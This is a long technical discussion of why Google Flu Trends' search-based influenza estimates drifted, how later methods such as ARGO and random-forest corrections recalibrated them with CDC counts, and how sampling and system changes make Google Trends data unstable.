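In the earlier illustrative equation, Q = g[pa + (1 − p)b], invariance can fail without any change to the model. Suppose an analyst works out the constants correctly in 2007, with a = 0.02, b = 0.0002 and g = 1, and never updates them. Suppose also that by 2012, people who are well search for flu 50% more often (b = 0.0003), and changes to the search page add 10% to all flu searches (g = 1.1).

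| Share of people ill | Reading in 2007 | Reading in 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% | 1.8% |
| 2% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| 4% | 4.0% | 5.0% |

In 2007, a reading of 2.8% means that 2.8% of people are ill, but in 2012 the same reading means that 2% are. Within each year, the readings form a straight line when plotted against the true figures, so the correlation is 1. The instrument is therefore still valid in 2012 for finding the week when illness peaked, but not for reporting how many people are ill or for comparing 2012 with 2007.

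The real GFT did not meet this invariance condition over time or across places. Under a single version of the model, its estimates were slightly too low relative to visits for influenza-like illness (ILI) at the autumn 2009 peak and far too high in January 2013. In 2012–13, it also responded more strongly to ILI visits in New York City than nationally. These comparisons test invariance with respect to ILI visits, so they show a failure with respect to influenza only if visits had a stable relation to influenza over the same period.

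### Changes in the official count

The CDC's written definition of ILI did not change while GFT was running, so a new definition can't explain any of GFT's errors. Ortiz and colleagues include the condition that the illness has no known cause other than influenza, and Kandula and Shaman leave it out, but both are summarizing the same definition. The CDC removed the condition only in the 2021–22 season, six years after Google stopped publishing estimates.

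Counts under the old definition could change even if its wording and the amount of illness stayed the same, because they depended on how often doctors identified other viruses. Suppose 100 of 2,500 patients have a fever and a cough, which gives 4%. If 20 of them have RSV and doctors start to identify half of those cases, the count falls to 90 and the percentage to 3.6%.

The network of reporting providers was also growing. If the 1,300 that reported each week in 2008–09 averaged 2% ILI visits and the 500 added by 2012–13 were children's clinics averaging 4%, the combined figure would be about 2.6%, assuming equal numbers of patients at each provider. The CDC weights its figures by state population, but that would not correct for a different mix of clinics within each state. The example is hypothetical, and nobody has shown that growth in the network had an effect this large. That growth could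 not have doubled the gap between GFT and the official figure in a few weeks of one winter.

Changes in how often ill people seek care are better documented. Ill adults were more likely to see a doctor in spring 2009 than in 2007, so the official percentage did not have a fixed relationship to illness either.

The CDC's first releases also had errors. Kandula and Shaman found that in the region that includes California, excluding 2012–13, the mean squared error was 0.681 for the first releases and 0.695 for GFT. The two were therefore about equally accurate as estimates of the eventual ILI percentage there.

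Since the 2021–22 change, patients with a confirmed case of another virus can be counted as ILI cases if they have the symptoms. Fitting a search model to official figures from both before and after that season therefore mixes two different quantities. A model fitted only to the earlier figures could give estimates that are too low afterward, even if people search as they did before.

### Data that nobody collected as a measurement

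David Lazer, the first author of *The Parable of Google Flu*, discussed the general problem in a 2015 essay for the Social Science Research Council. He wrote about data that companies and agencies collect passively, such as phone records, card payments and searches. Researchers have to find a scientific use for this data, which they would not have chosen to collect.

Lazer's best case is income data from the US tax authority. Reported income is very close to something economists want to study, the figures are exact to the dollar, and the law requires people to provide them. Phone records are much harder to use. A call might be to a spouse, a hotel or a dry cleaner, so the number of calls is not a clear measure of friendship or anything else social scientists study. A search for "flu symptoms" is ambiguous in the same way. *2.3.4 Incomplete*, a section of the textbook *Bit by Bit* on social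 research in the digital age, likewise describes construct validity as an even greater problem with data not created for research.

The essay also describes "construct instability", contrasting Google with the US Census Bureau. When the Bureau changes its racial categories, it tests the new ones, works out how they correspond to the old ones, and weighs the benefit against the loss of continuity. Google changed its search engine without checking how this would affect GFT, and its engineers had no reason to keep the search data comparable over time. Lazer thought these changes probably caused GFT's large overestimates. The evidence for this is circumstantial, but his contrast holds even if the overestimates had another cause.

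"Construct instability" covers two different problems. The first is a change in the construct itself. One of Lazer's examples is the value of a dollar in 1900 and in 2000. A dollar in 2000 could buy antibiotics, which no amount of money could buy in 1900, so it is unclear what comparing the two would mean. The second is a change in the relation between the construct and its measure. Between 2009 and 2013, the relation between influenza and searches changed, but influenza did not change in the way the value of a dollar did. This is a failure of invariance, which researchers can detect and correct if they have other evidence about influenza.

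Ortiz and colleagues warned in 2011 that estimates based on one search engine may become less accurate if people move to others. A company's share of searches can stay high overall while particular groups leave, and the remaining users may search differently when they are ill.

Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach, in *Measurement and Fairness* (2021), recommend stating such assumptions in a measurement model, a statistical model that connects an unobservable construct to things people can observe, so that researchers can examine each one. GFT's equation had one term for ILI visits, one for searches and none for influenza, so it was not a measurement model of influenza. Such a model would need one equation for how influenza, other infections and people's readiness to see a doctor produce visits, and another for how influenza, other infections, worry and the search page produce searches. Researchers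 could not estimate so many unknowns from visits and searches alone. Writing the equations down would have shown which other data they needed, starting with laboratory tests and some measure of news coverage.

### Whether only prediction counts

A defender of GFT could reply that most of this is irrelevant. Google built GFT to estimate the CDC's percentage before the CDC published it, and Ginsberg and colleagues defined their target that way. On this instrumentalist view, a model is a tool for prediction, and it doesn't matter whether it measures anything else. The psychologist Anne Anastasi, whom Cronbach and Meehl quote, went further and called any claim that a test measures more than its criterion "pure speculation."

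The reply is strong. GFT was never meant to predict laboratory results, so its 0.72 correlation with laboratory tests does not count against it. The reply also makes searches for RSV and strep throat acceptable. A clinic deciding how many nurses it needs next week needs to know how many people will come in with a fever, whichever infection they have. Once their model also used recent official figures, Hansen and colleagues even got their lowest errors with the most seasonal queries, few of which were about illness.

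But Ginsberg and colleagues also hoped that GFT would help officials decide where to send extra vaccine. Flu vaccine does not protect against RSV, so using GFT's estimates to decide where to send it makes sense only if they contain information about influenza.

GFT's most visible failures, in spring 2009 and January 2013, were failures of prediction. Instrumentalists judge GFT by its predictions, so these count as errors even if they give up the claim that it measured influenza.

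GFT's past predictions also could not have shown which queries would fail, because searches about bronchitis symptoms matched ILI visits well until the pandemic. Cronbach and Meehl argued that people who use tests in practice have to rely on constructs for this reason. A counselor often has to forecast how someone will behave in a situation for which no correlation exists, and can do so only from a general understanding of anxiety. When a new virus appears in April, health officials likewise need to know why people search, because they have no record of how people searched in a similar outbreak.

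The two standards can conflict. When worry helped push up ILI visits in late April 2009, a perfect predictor of visits would have jumped too. GFT's low estimate was therefore an error as a prediction of the CDC's figure, but it may have been an advantage as an indicator of influenza.

An instrumentalist can answer that nobody should have left the model alone for years, and frequent comparison with the official figures would have caught both large failures within weeks. This is the best version of the reply, but it changes the tool into one that needs the CDC's figures every week instead of only when Google fitted the model. The model could then estimate flu levels for the one or two weeks before the next official figure, but in a new kind of outbreak its first estimates would still depend on how people had searched in earlier ones.

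## Correcting search estimates with delayed official counts

Every Friday during flu season, the CDC published a figure that could be used to measure GFT's error from a week earlier. Until 2014, Google used these figures to build its models but ignored them while a model was running. To recalibrate, an analyst compares GFT's recent estimates with the official percentages as they arrive and adjusts the newest estimate to account for the difference. The estimate is still based on current search data, and only the correction depends on older figures.

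Recalibration can remove a lasting drift almost completely. In the earlier example of an instrument that had drifted by 2012, the readings were 1.8%, 2.8% and 5.0% when the true shares of people ill were 1%, 2% and 4%. An analyst who knows the true shares for the lowest and highest readings can draw a straight line through those two points and use it to convert the middle reading to 1.9%, close to the true 2%. A sudden change, such as news coverage doubling flu searches this week, is harder to correct because the official figure needed to detect the error does not come out until next week.

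### Adding old counts and recent errors

Lazer and colleagues printed three equations that estimate this week's flu visits with the help of the CDC's past figures. They assumed that the newest official figure was two weeks old, which is right for anyone making an estimate before the CDC's Friday release. The simplest equation is:

flu(t) = α + β₁ flu(t−2)

Here flu(t) is the official percentage for week *t*, and a regression on past data supplies α and β₁. A fuller version adds two older figures and the time of year:

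flu(t) = α + β₁ flu(t−2) + β₂ flu(t−3) + β₃ flu(t−4) + Σ γᵢ weekᵢ(t)

The variable weekᵢ(t) is 1 if week *t* is the *i*-th week of the year and 0 otherwise, so γᵢ moves the estimate up or down by the amount that is usual for that week. This equation uses no searches. The combined model brings in GFT:

flu(t) = α + β₁ gflu(t) + β₂ flu(t−2) + β₃ [gflu(t−2) − flu(t−2)] + β₄ [gflu(t−3) − flu(t−3)] + Σ γᵢ weekᵢ(t)

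GFT's estimate for week *t* is gflu(t), and the square brackets contain its errors from two and three weeks earlier. If β₁ is 1, β₃ is −1 and all the other coefficients are zero, the equation subtracts the error from two weeks before. For the week of January 13, 2013, that gives 10.56 − 3.97 = 6.59%, compared with the official figure of 4.52%. The earlier calculation, which subtracted the error from one week before, gave 4.78%. An extra week of delay therefore adds almost two percentage points to the corrected estimate's error when GFT's own error is growing quickly.

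For their 2014 critique in *Science*, Lazer and his coauthors had tested models with these inputs on weeks they had not used to fit the coefficients. The mean absolute error, the average size of the errors regardless of direction, was 0.486 percentage points for GFT alone, 0.311 for the model with only past CDC figures and the time of year, and 0.232 for the model that combined them with GFT. All the differences were statistically significant.

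Official figures that were at least two weeks old were a better guide to current flu levels than GFT was. But adding GFT to those figures reduced their error by a quarter, so the search data contained information the old figures lacked.

### Google's repairs

Google's engineers first tried to fix the search model itself. Copeland and colleagues, who thought news coverage had caused the error, described two changes. One reduced the influence of certain queries when an independent measure showed heavy flu news. The other gave each query its own coefficient instead of adding all the queries together.

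When each query has its own coefficient, a regression with more queries than weeks of data can fit the past perfectly by chance. Regularization limits this by adding a penalty for large coefficients. One version, the lasso, penalizes their absolute size. If the inputs are uncorrelated and on the same scale, the lasso moves every coefficient toward zero by the same amount and drops any that reach zero. If that amount is 0.10, a coefficient of 0.30 becomes 0.20 and one of 0.05 becomes zero. Ridge regression penalizes squared size, which shrinks coefficients without dropping any. ElasticNet, the method Google preferred, combines the two penalties.

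Copeland and colleagues published results for five weeks around the 2012–13 peak. BSTS is a statistical model designed for data that change over time.

| Week beginning | CDC | GFT | GFT retrained on 2003–2012 | Lasso | ElasticNet | BSTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 23, 2012 | 6.07% | 7.90% | 6.17% | 6.74% | 5.26% | 4.18% |
| December 30, 2012 | 4.65% | 8.62% | 6.38% | 6.03% | 5.15% | 5.38% |
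| January 6, 2013 | 4.33% | 10.11% | 7.62% | 7.14% | 6.20% | 6.25% |
| January 13, 2013 | 4.52% | 10.56% | 8.21% | 6.88% | 5.82% | 6.27% |
| January 20, 2013 | 4.22% | 9.41% | 7.44% | 6.35% | 5.39% | 6.27% |
| Average error | | 4.6 points | 2.4 points | 1.9 points | 1.1 points | 1.7 points |

Retraining the old model roughly halved the average error, and ElasticNet halved it again, but ElasticNet's estimate for the week of January 13 was still 29% too high. The test also covered only five weeks, and the engineers already knew how that winter had turned out when they chose their method.

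Much simpler corrections would have done about as well or better. In the last four of these weeks, ElasticNet's average error was 1.2 points. Subtracting the previous week's error from GFT's published estimate would have given an average error of 1.3 points. Ignoring searches and repeating the CDC's figure for the previous week would have given an average error of 0.6 points, judged by the settled figures.

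It is unclear which of these methods Google introduced in 2013. Copeland and colleagues wrote that they had addressed the problem by damping news spikes and using ElasticNet. A year later, Stefansen wrote that the model launched for the 2013–14 season had been retrained "still using the original method."

Lazer and colleagues found that the new model improved on the old one but still peaked about 30% above the CDC's figure in 2013–14. It was too high in 23 of 31 weeks (74%), compared with 100 of 108 weeks (93%) for the old model. In the six weeks for which they had estimates from both models, the new estimates were about 12% lower on average but rose and fell almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96. They therefore questioned whether Google had captured the relation between searches and illness any better or had merely lowered its estimates. They also warned that damping searches during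 heavy news coverage could cause errors in a winter when flu was also widespread.

GFT's errors were also still correlated from one week to the next, nationally and in nine of ten regions. Over its first 30 weeks, the 2013 model had a mean absolute error of 0.211 points, compared with 0.233 for a model using past CDC figures and the time of year, and 0.085 for the combined model. Thirty weeks were too few for these national differences to be statistically significant. But when Lazer and colleagues compared the models across regions, the combined model's advantage over GFT was highly significant.

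Google accepted the main point the following autumn, when Stefansen announced that the 2014 model would use official CDC data throughout the season, as many of the best published methods already did. Kandula and Shaman found no marked improvement over earlier models. The new model's errors in 2014–15 were similar in size to those in some earlier seasons.

That judgment doesn't account for how hard the season was to estimate. According to Yang and colleagues, the typical error of GFT's national estimates was about 0.35 points in 2013–14 and 0.33 in 2014–15. Repeating the CDC's previous weekly figure would have given typical errors of 0.35 and 0.47. GFT's error was therefore no lower than this simple method's in the first season, but 30% lower in the second. This suggests that the official data helped, but one season is little evidence, and Google stopped publishing estimates before there was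 another.

### Refitting every week

Outside researchers had already gone further by re-estimating the whole model every week. For *What Can Digital Disease Detection Learn*, Santillana, Zhang and colleagues took the 100 queries that best matched flu visits up to March 2009 and gave each its own coefficient. Each week they refit all the coefficients with the lasso, using CDC figures that were at least two weeks old.

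In 2012–13 their model's typical error was 0.9 points, compared with 2.2 for GFT, although its correlation with the official series was slightly lower (0.919 against 0.927). It estimated a peak of 7.7%, while GFT estimated 10.6% and the CDC's figure was 6.1%.

The model still missed that peak by a wide margin, but it changed within two weeks, once the official figures showed the error. For example, queries about "flu incubation" began to lower the estimate, and "flu symptoms" gained weight. Seasonal queries on the list, such as "st louis cardinals spring training," had coefficients close to zero almost throughout, so nobody needed to remove them.

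Yang, Santillana and Kou built on this method in 2015 with ARGO, short for "AutoRegression with GOogle search data." An autoregressive model estimates a series from its own past values. Yang and colleagues combined one with searches:

y(t) = μ + Σ αⱼ y(t−j) + Σ βᵢ Xᵢ(t) + ε(t)

Here y(t) is the log-odds of the CDC's percentage in week *t*, and Xᵢ(t) is the logarithm of the search volume for query *i* in the same week. ARGO produces an estimate as follows:

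1. **Past flu levels.** The first sum runs over the previous 52 weeks, each with its own coefficient αⱼ. Last week's level shows roughly where flu is now, and the level a year ago shows what is normal for the season.
2. **Current searches.** The second sum runs over 100 queries, each with its own coefficient βᵢ.
3. **Regularization.** With the constant μ, this makes 153 unknowns. The lasso finds the values that minimize the squared errors plus λ(Σ|αⱼ| + Σ|βᵢ|), where a larger λ sets more coefficients to zero.
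4. **A moving window.** The fit uses only the latest 104 weeks, so old search habits drop out of the data after two years.
5. **Repetition.** When the CDC publishes a new figure, the window moves forward by a week and the computer estimates all 153 values again.

The model has more unknowns than weeks of data, so an ordinary regression could not produce a unique answer. The researchers used a single penalty setting, λ, for both past flu levels and searches because they got very noisy results when they tried to choose more than one from 104 weeks of data.

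ARGO kept an average of 14 queries per week, compared with 38 for the method of Santillana and colleagues. Most queries add little to an estimate that already includes last week's flu level. The researchers also chose a new list of 100 queries after the pandemic. The March 2009 list had included seasonal queries such as "march vacation" and "basketball standings." Because the pandemic spread outside winter, it became easier to tell these queries from ones related to flu, and almost all of the queries on the May 2010 list were about flu.

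The table gives typical errors (root mean square errors) in percentage points, calculated from the relative errors published by Yang and colleagues.

| Period | Last week's CDC figure | Model of the last three CDC figures | GFT | GFT with the last three CDC figures | ARGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic, March to December 2009 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| 2010–11 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
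| 2011–12 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| 2012–13 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 2.22 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| 2013–14 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| 2014–15 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| March 2009 to July 2015 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.77 | 0.32 | 0.21 |

ARGO had the lowest error in every winter. Over the whole period, its typical error was 39% lower than the error from repeating last week's figure. During the pandemic, GFT combined with recent CDC figures did slightly better, but Google had fitted those GFT estimates partly to data from the pandemic.

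Yang and colleagues also report that ARGO was 12.85 times as efficient as "GFT (Oct 2014)." Efficiency here is the ratio of mean squared errors, which exaggerates differences in typical error. The GFT label is also misleading, because the archived 2012–13 estimates that dominate the ratio came from the 2009 model. In 2014–15, the only season that tested the 2014 model, the ratio was about 2.6.

The estimates are retrospective. Each one used only data that would have existed at the time, and using the CDC's unrevised figures made almost no difference. But the researchers already knew how most of these winters had gone when they designed ARGO, and they may have favored settings that happened to fit those winters.

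ARGO's clearest errors came when flu levels or search behavior changed abruptly. It underestimated flu visits in the week ending May 2, 2009, when the new virus first dominated the news, because past flu levels pulled the estimate toward the spring norm. By the following week, it gave more weight to searches and less to past flu levels. In 2012–13, the surge in searches made it overestimate flu visits, and it placed the peak one week late, compared with two weeks for the method of Santillana and colleagues and about four for GFT.

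The correction in May 2009 also shows a drawback of recalibration. Worry had probably inflated doctor visits that week, so refitting may have moved ARGO closer to the official figure but further from the true amount of influenza.

### What searches add to last week's figure

A corrected estimate can be accurate mainly because it includes official figures. To measure how much the search data contribute, researchers need to compare it with an estimate that uses the same official figures but no search data.

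In 2010, Sharad Goel and colleagues found that GFT was not much more accurate than a simple projection from CDC figures that were typically two weeks old. In the South Atlantic region, a model based on two weeks of past flu levels did better than one based on searches, according to Messy Matters' *The Future is Yesterday*. A model using both did slightly better than either.

Later studies found larger gains from combining search estimates with official counts. *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches* compared a model based on past flu levels with one that also included GFT, and kept updating both. When the official figures were only one week old, adding GFT reduced the mean absolute error on new weeks by between 16.0% and 52.7%, depending on how many past weeks the researchers used to fit the models. Using fewer weeks lets a model adapt quickly but leaves few data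 points, while using more weeks keeps data from before people's search habits changed.

Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, argued for simply estimating that this week's percentage equals last week's. This "recency heuristic" uses one number and has no coefficients to fit. From March 2007 to August 2015, its mean absolute error was 0.20 percentage points, compared with 0.38 for GFT. It was also closer than GFT in most weeks in each of ten regions. A regression on the same single number did about equally well. Using the figure from the same time in the previous year gave an error of 0.73.

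Katsikopoulos and colleagues attributed the result partly to the advantage of simple rules when conditions are unstable. A rule that uses only last week's data can't overfit data from past winters, and searches made out of curiosity don't affect it. Castle, in *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, doubted that simplicity was the reason and pointed to adaptability instead.

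The evidence favors Castle. GFT's original equation was also very simple, and it failed because Google left it unchanged. ARGO has 153 unknowns and was more accurate than last week's figure in all six periods in the table above.

Another weakness of the recency rule is that it can never report a rise in flu visits before the CDC does, which GFT was built to do. If visits rise from 2% to 3% to 4.5% in successive weeks, the rule gives 2% in the second week and 3% in the third. An average error doesn't show this lag.

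Yang and colleagues correlated each method's week-to-week changes with those in the official series. Over the whole period, the correlation was 0.44 for repeating last week's figure, 0.71 for GFT and 0.76 for ARGO. GFT often had the level badly wrong but gave a better indication of whether flu was rising or falling. Official figures provide the level but show changes late, so combining the two works better than using either alone.

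### Comparing GFT with the CDC's first releases

Kandula and Shaman objected that most earlier studies had judged GFT using the CDC's settled figures, although an official in the middle of an epidemic had only the incomplete first releases. They therefore measured the errors of both GFT and the first releases against the settled figures.

Excluding 2012–13, the mean squared error, averaged over the country and ten regions, was 0.364 for GFT and 0.143 for the CDC's first releases, a ratio of about 2.5. The square roots give typical errors of 0.60 and 0.38 points, so GFT's typical error was 1.6 times as large. GFT was less accurate than the first releases, but its estimates were available about a week sooner.

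They then corrected GFT with a random forest, a method that averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts past weeks into groups by simple conditions, such as whether GFT's estimate was above a certain level, and predicts the average outcome of the group the new week falls into. The inputs were GFT's estimates for the current week and the three before it, and the CDC's figures for those three earlier weeks.

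The table gives mean squared errors. The column for past CDC figures shows the error of a standard time-series model that forecast the current week without search data.

| Season | Forecast from past CDC figures | GFT | Corrected GFT | CDC's first release, about a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–11 | 0.317 | 0.546 | 0.214 | 0.181 |
| 2011–12 | 0.187 | 0.355 | 0.152 | 0.158 |
| 2012–13 | 0.431 | 5.753 | 0.617 | 0.175 |
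| 2013–14 | 0.273 | 0.290 | 0.221 | 0.083 |
| 2014–15 | 0.420 | 0.342 | 0.268 | 0.119 |

The correction reduced GFT's overall error by 44%, excluding 2012–13. The reduction for that season was 80% according to the paper's abstract, but 89% when calculated from the figures in its table. Kandula and Shaman concluded that a simple correction could have prevented GFT's extreme failures.

Their data support this in four of the five seasons, when corrected GFT was more accurate than the forecast without searches. In 2012–13 it was less accurate, even though the correction had removed nearly nine tenths of the error.

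Because the random forest averages past outcomes, its estimate can't exceed the highest official figure in its training data. This limit helped in January 2013, when GFT's estimates were far above anything the CDC had reported. But if flu levels actually rose above that figure, the corrected estimate would be too low.

The CDC's first releases were more accurate than corrected GFT in every season except 2011–12, when the two were almost equal. Corrected GFT gave a somewhat less accurate estimate about a week earlier. Kandula and Shaman also wrote that corrected GFT was more accurate than the first releases, but their results do not show this. The errors they used for the comparison match those of the forecast from past CDC figures, as the averages in their other tables confirm.

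An extra week of data is useful for forecasting. When Kandula and Shaman added the corrected estimate to the official series, the mean squared error of forecasts one to four weeks ahead fell by about a fifth, from 0.761 to 0.605. The error fell nationally and in eight of the ten regions. Forecasts that used uncorrected GFT were almost always worse than forecasts from CDC figures alone when the 2012–13 season was included, and about equally good when it was excluded.

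Katsikopoulos and colleagues responded by rerunning their own test with the first releases. The recency rule's mean absolute error rose from 0.20 to 0.27 and GFT's rose from 0.38 to 0.42, so the recency rule was still more accurate, but by a smaller margin. The rerun left out most of three summers, for which there were no first releases. Errors are usually small in summer, so the omission probably accounts for part of both increases.

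Katsikopoulos and colleagues asked whether GFT was better than the newest number an official already had, which described the previous week. Kandula and Shaman's ratio of 2.5 compares GFT with a number describing the same week, which the official did not have yet. Kandula and Shaman also left out GFT's worst season, averaged over regions, and squared the errors, while Katsikopoulos and colleagues included every season and used absolute errors for the whole country. GFT alone looks poor by either standard. Neither result is evidence against a corrected version, which Katsikopoulos and colleagues did not test.

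### Recalibrating or refitting

The combined equation and the random forest adjust GFT's output without changing its model, while ARGO re-estimates the weight of each search query. Adjusting the output takes little data, since the combined equation needs only two recent errors, but it can't separate a query that has stopped tracking flu from the others in the sum. Re-estimating the weights can do this, but it needs many weeks of data from after that happens.

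Hoffman, Salerno and colleagues (2025), in *Some models are useful, but when?*, treated the choice as an investment decision. The owner of an aging model can retain it, recalibrate it with a small sample of new data, or pay to refit it. They scored each option with a formula from finance:

U = −E(MSE) − (λ/2)σ²(risk) − (θ/2)σ²(ambiguity)

E(MSE) is the expected mean squared error. Risk is the ordinary variation from one sample to another, and ambiguity is uncertainty about how far the model has drifted. The owner chooses λ and θ to set how much weight each kind of uncertainty gets. Recalibration involves more ambiguity because the owner must commit to it before knowing how well it will work.

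They applied this to GFT's estimates for the region that includes New York and New Jersey. With data up to mid-2008, keeping the model was the best choice for almost every combination of λ and θ. With another year of data, recalibrating was best for about half of the combinations and refitting for the other half. By mid-2011, more than a year before the largest errors, refitting was best for almost all of them.

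The exact dates are not very reliable. Google never published its costs, so Hoffman and colleagues had to assume them, for example by setting the cost of a CDC data point at twice that of a Google one. They also treated the archived estimates as if they all came from a single aging model, although Google had replaced the model in September 2009. Still, the result fits what happened, since the estimates from the model refitted in 2009 were far too high by the first week of 2012.

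Refitting the model once a year would not have been enough. The estimates from Google's retrained model were still far too high in January 2013. A yearly refit can deal with slow changes in how people search, but correcting an error that appears within three weeks requires using each new official figure as it arrives.

### Places without an official count

All of these methods need a measure of flu that people trust more than the search data. The CDC's figures were good enough to correct GFT in the United States, but their quality also made GFT less necessary. Search estimates would be most useful in countries without such figures, but those countries would have no way to correct them.

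Stefansen, of Google, wrote that GFT could be "incredibly helpful for countries that don't have official flu tracking," and Messy Matters likewise described search data as most useful where internet access was ahead of public health services. But according to Copeland and colleagues, Google needed official flu data to build each model, which had limited the countries GFT could cover. The 2014 version, which was continuously corrected, ran only in the United States.

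An uncorrected model in a country without flu surveillance could drift as far as GFT did in 2012–13 without anyone knowing. Santillana and colleagues therefore listed the lack of official data in some places as one limit of their method.

Local estimates were one of GFT's attractions, but Kandula and Shaman found much larger errors for states than for the regions containing them. While GFT was running, outside researchers could correct its national and regional estimates but not most of its state ones, because the CDC did not publish flu percentages for individual states until the 2017–18 season, two years after GFT closed.

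State figures have since made local correction possible, and *Use Internet search data to accurately track state level influenza epidemics* extended ARGO to states with a model called ARGOX. The search data are weaker at the state level because Google Trends, their public source, gives a query a value of zero when too few people in a state have searched for it. A zero can therefore mean missing data rather than no interest.

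A new epidemic temporarily causes the same problem everywhere, because in its first week there are no official figures from which to learn how people search for the disease.

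## Search data and other platform measures since Google Flu Trends

In *Drifting*, a section of the textbook *Bit by Bit*, the sociologist Matthew Salganik gives three reasons why data from an online service can drift: changes in who uses it (population drift), in how they use it (behavioral drift) and in the system itself (system drift). Behavioral drift can make an accurate count misleading. During the 2013 Gezi protests in Turkey, many people stopped using the protest hashtags once the protests became the main story, because everyone already knew the topic. A researcher counting hashtags would have seen interest appear to fade while the protests intensified.

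Behavioral drift affected GFT in spring 2009, when sick people searched less for complications of flu, and probably again in January 2013, when worried people searched more. The new search suggestions Google introduced in 2011 and 2012 were system drift, though their effect on flu searches is unknown. Population drift is the hardest to assess, because Google published no data on who was searching.

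### How Google Trends turns searches into an index

Since GFT closed, researchers have mostly relied on Google Trends, a free website that shows how popular a search term has been since 2004. It reports an index from 0 to 100 instead of a number of searches. Google calculates the index roughly as follows:

1. It takes a sample of all searches, because the full logs would be too large to process quickly.
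2. It divides the searches for the term by all searches in the same place and period, which gives a query fraction.
3. It sets the highest value in the chosen period to 100 and scales the others to match.
4. It shows a zero where very few people searched for the term.

The scaling can change old values even when the underlying search data haven't changed. Suppose a term makes up 0.01%, 0.02% and 0.04% of searches in three successive weeks. Trends shows 25, 50 and 100. If the share reaches 0.08% in the fourth week, a new download shows 13, 25, 50 and 100. Researchers therefore can't simply join two downloads. In July 2025 Google began testing an API that keeps the same scale across requests, but Rijo (2026) reports in *Explaining Google Trends* that users still had to apply for access a year later.

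Sampling adds random error. If a sample contains *k* searches for a term, the typical error is about 1/√k of the count, which is 1% for 10,000 searches, 10% for 100 and 32% for 10. Repeating a request on different days can reveal this error. Djorno, Santillana and Yang (2025), in *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing*, explain that Google stores each result for up to 24 hours and draws a new sample at midnight, Coordinated Universal Time. Someone who repeats the request before then gets the same chart and may wrongly conclude that the data are exact.

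Google also adds small random fluctuations to protect privacy and warns that an isolated spike in a rarely used term may not reflect any real searches. Its FAQ did not mention this noise in September 2025 but did by July 2026.

### What repeated requests found

The economist Simon van Norden complained that the Google Trends values for past years no longer matched those researchers had originally downloaded. He cited the job and welfare searches that Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, and Hyunyoung Choi had used to estimate claims for unemployment benefits. In Econbrowser's *Can Google Trends Data Be Replicated?* (2017), Varian answered that data from 2011 and 2017 could differ partly because the index comes from a sample that varies from day to day.

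The variation can be large enough to change a study's conclusion. In *The (mis)use of Google Trends data in the social sciences*, Hölzl, Keusch and Sajons describe identical requests, made on different days, that produced opposite trends. Results tend to be consistent for popular terms over at least five years, but much less so for rare terms and small countries. This undermines one of the main reasons for using search data, their coverage of places and subjects that surveys don't reach.

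Few researchers checked for the problem. Hölzl and colleagues reviewed 360 social science studies that used Google Trends and were published up to December 2021, excluding studies of the spread of disease.

| Precaution | Share of studies |
|---|---|
| Gave a reason for the choice of search terms | 58% |
| Checked that the terms measured what they were meant to measure | 35% |
| Acknowledged that Google's users may differ from the population | 15% |
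| Downloaded more than one sample | 7% |

Only four of the 360 studies dealt with all of these problems. The share of studies that checked validity fell from 44% in 2014 to 33% in 2021, so the publicity about GFT's errors does not seem to have made such checks more common.

In *Evaluating single-sample Google Trends research studies*, Raubenheimer, Buckley and colleagues (2023) tested how much results depend on the sample Google Trends returns. They repeated the analyses from four published studies, including a 2014 paper by Lazer and colleagues, on 130 samples each. The effect ranged from minor changes to significantly different outcomes. This variation doesn't affect the central finding against GFT, that it was too high in 100 of 108 weeks, because that finding compares GFT's published estimates with the CDC's figures and doesn't use Trends samples.

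Raubenheimer and colleagues got the best estimates by averaging all 130 samples. If the samples are independent, averaging that many reduces the random error to about an eleventh. But collecting them at one a day would take more than four months, which is too long for estimating this week's flu level. In *Simulating the inconsistencies of Google Trends data*, Cebrián and Domenech simulated the sampling process and found that averaging only partly solves the problem.

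### Changes to the data collection

Averaging also can't correct for a change in how Google collects the data. Google announced improvements to Trends in 2011, 2016 and 2022. The first was to how it assigns searches to places. In notes on its charts, Google describes the other two only as improvements to its data collection system.

Myburgh (2022), in *Infodemiologists Beware*, was able to measure the effect of the 2022 change largely by luck. In June 2022 he had downloaded weekly data on 421 topics in 30 countries for another project, using Google Health Trends, a restricted service that gives researchers the probability of a search instead of an index. On July 18 Google switched to a more comprehensive sample and revised all the data from January 1, 2022 onward. Myburgh downloaded the same data again four days later.

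Both downloads covered the same weeks, from January 2019 to May 2022. The searches people made in those weeks could not have changed between the June and July downloads, so any difference beyond ordinary sampling error had to come from Google's system. The last column of the table is calculated from Myburgh's counts of unusually large differences.

| Year of the searches | Median correlation between the two downloads | Values that differed unusually |
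|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.955 | 2% |
| 2020 | 0.961 | 2% |
| 2021 | 0.956 | 2% |
| 2022 | 0.262 | 50% |

About three quarters of the unusual differences for 2022 were increases. The low correlation may make the problem look slightly worse than it was, because 21 weeks contain less seasonal rise and fall than a full year, but the shorter period would not explain why half of the values differed by an unusual amount. Anyone who used the new data to compare 2021 with 2022 would have seen interest in many subjects appear to rise because of the new sample.

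This is a pure case of system drift, and the evidence for it is much stronger than the evidence that search suggestions affected GFT. Salganik quotes the sociologist Otis Dudley Duncan on the problem: "if you want to measure change, don't change the measure." The new sample may well have been more accurate, but Myburgh had no way to find out, and greater accuracy would not have helped with comparisons over time.

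Google may make some changes without notice. Djorno and colleagues found that the number of zeros in their data rose by 40% at the start of 2024. For "nasal congestion" in Alaska, the proportion of zeros doubled between downloads made in February and April. They suspected another update, but in October 2024 the notes on Google's charts still listed no updates after 2022.

### Cleaning the data

Djorno and colleagues developed a way to clean Trends data before using them to forecast flu. They first grouped terms whose popularity rose and fell together and asked Google for each group's combined searches. Google applies its minimum to the combined count, so fewer weeks are reported as zero. In Tennessee, "cold virus," "high fever" and "symptoms of pneumonia" had zeros in 96%, 63% and 86% of weeks, respectively. Adding the three separate series together left 60% of weeks at zero, compared with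 40% when the terms were requested as a group.
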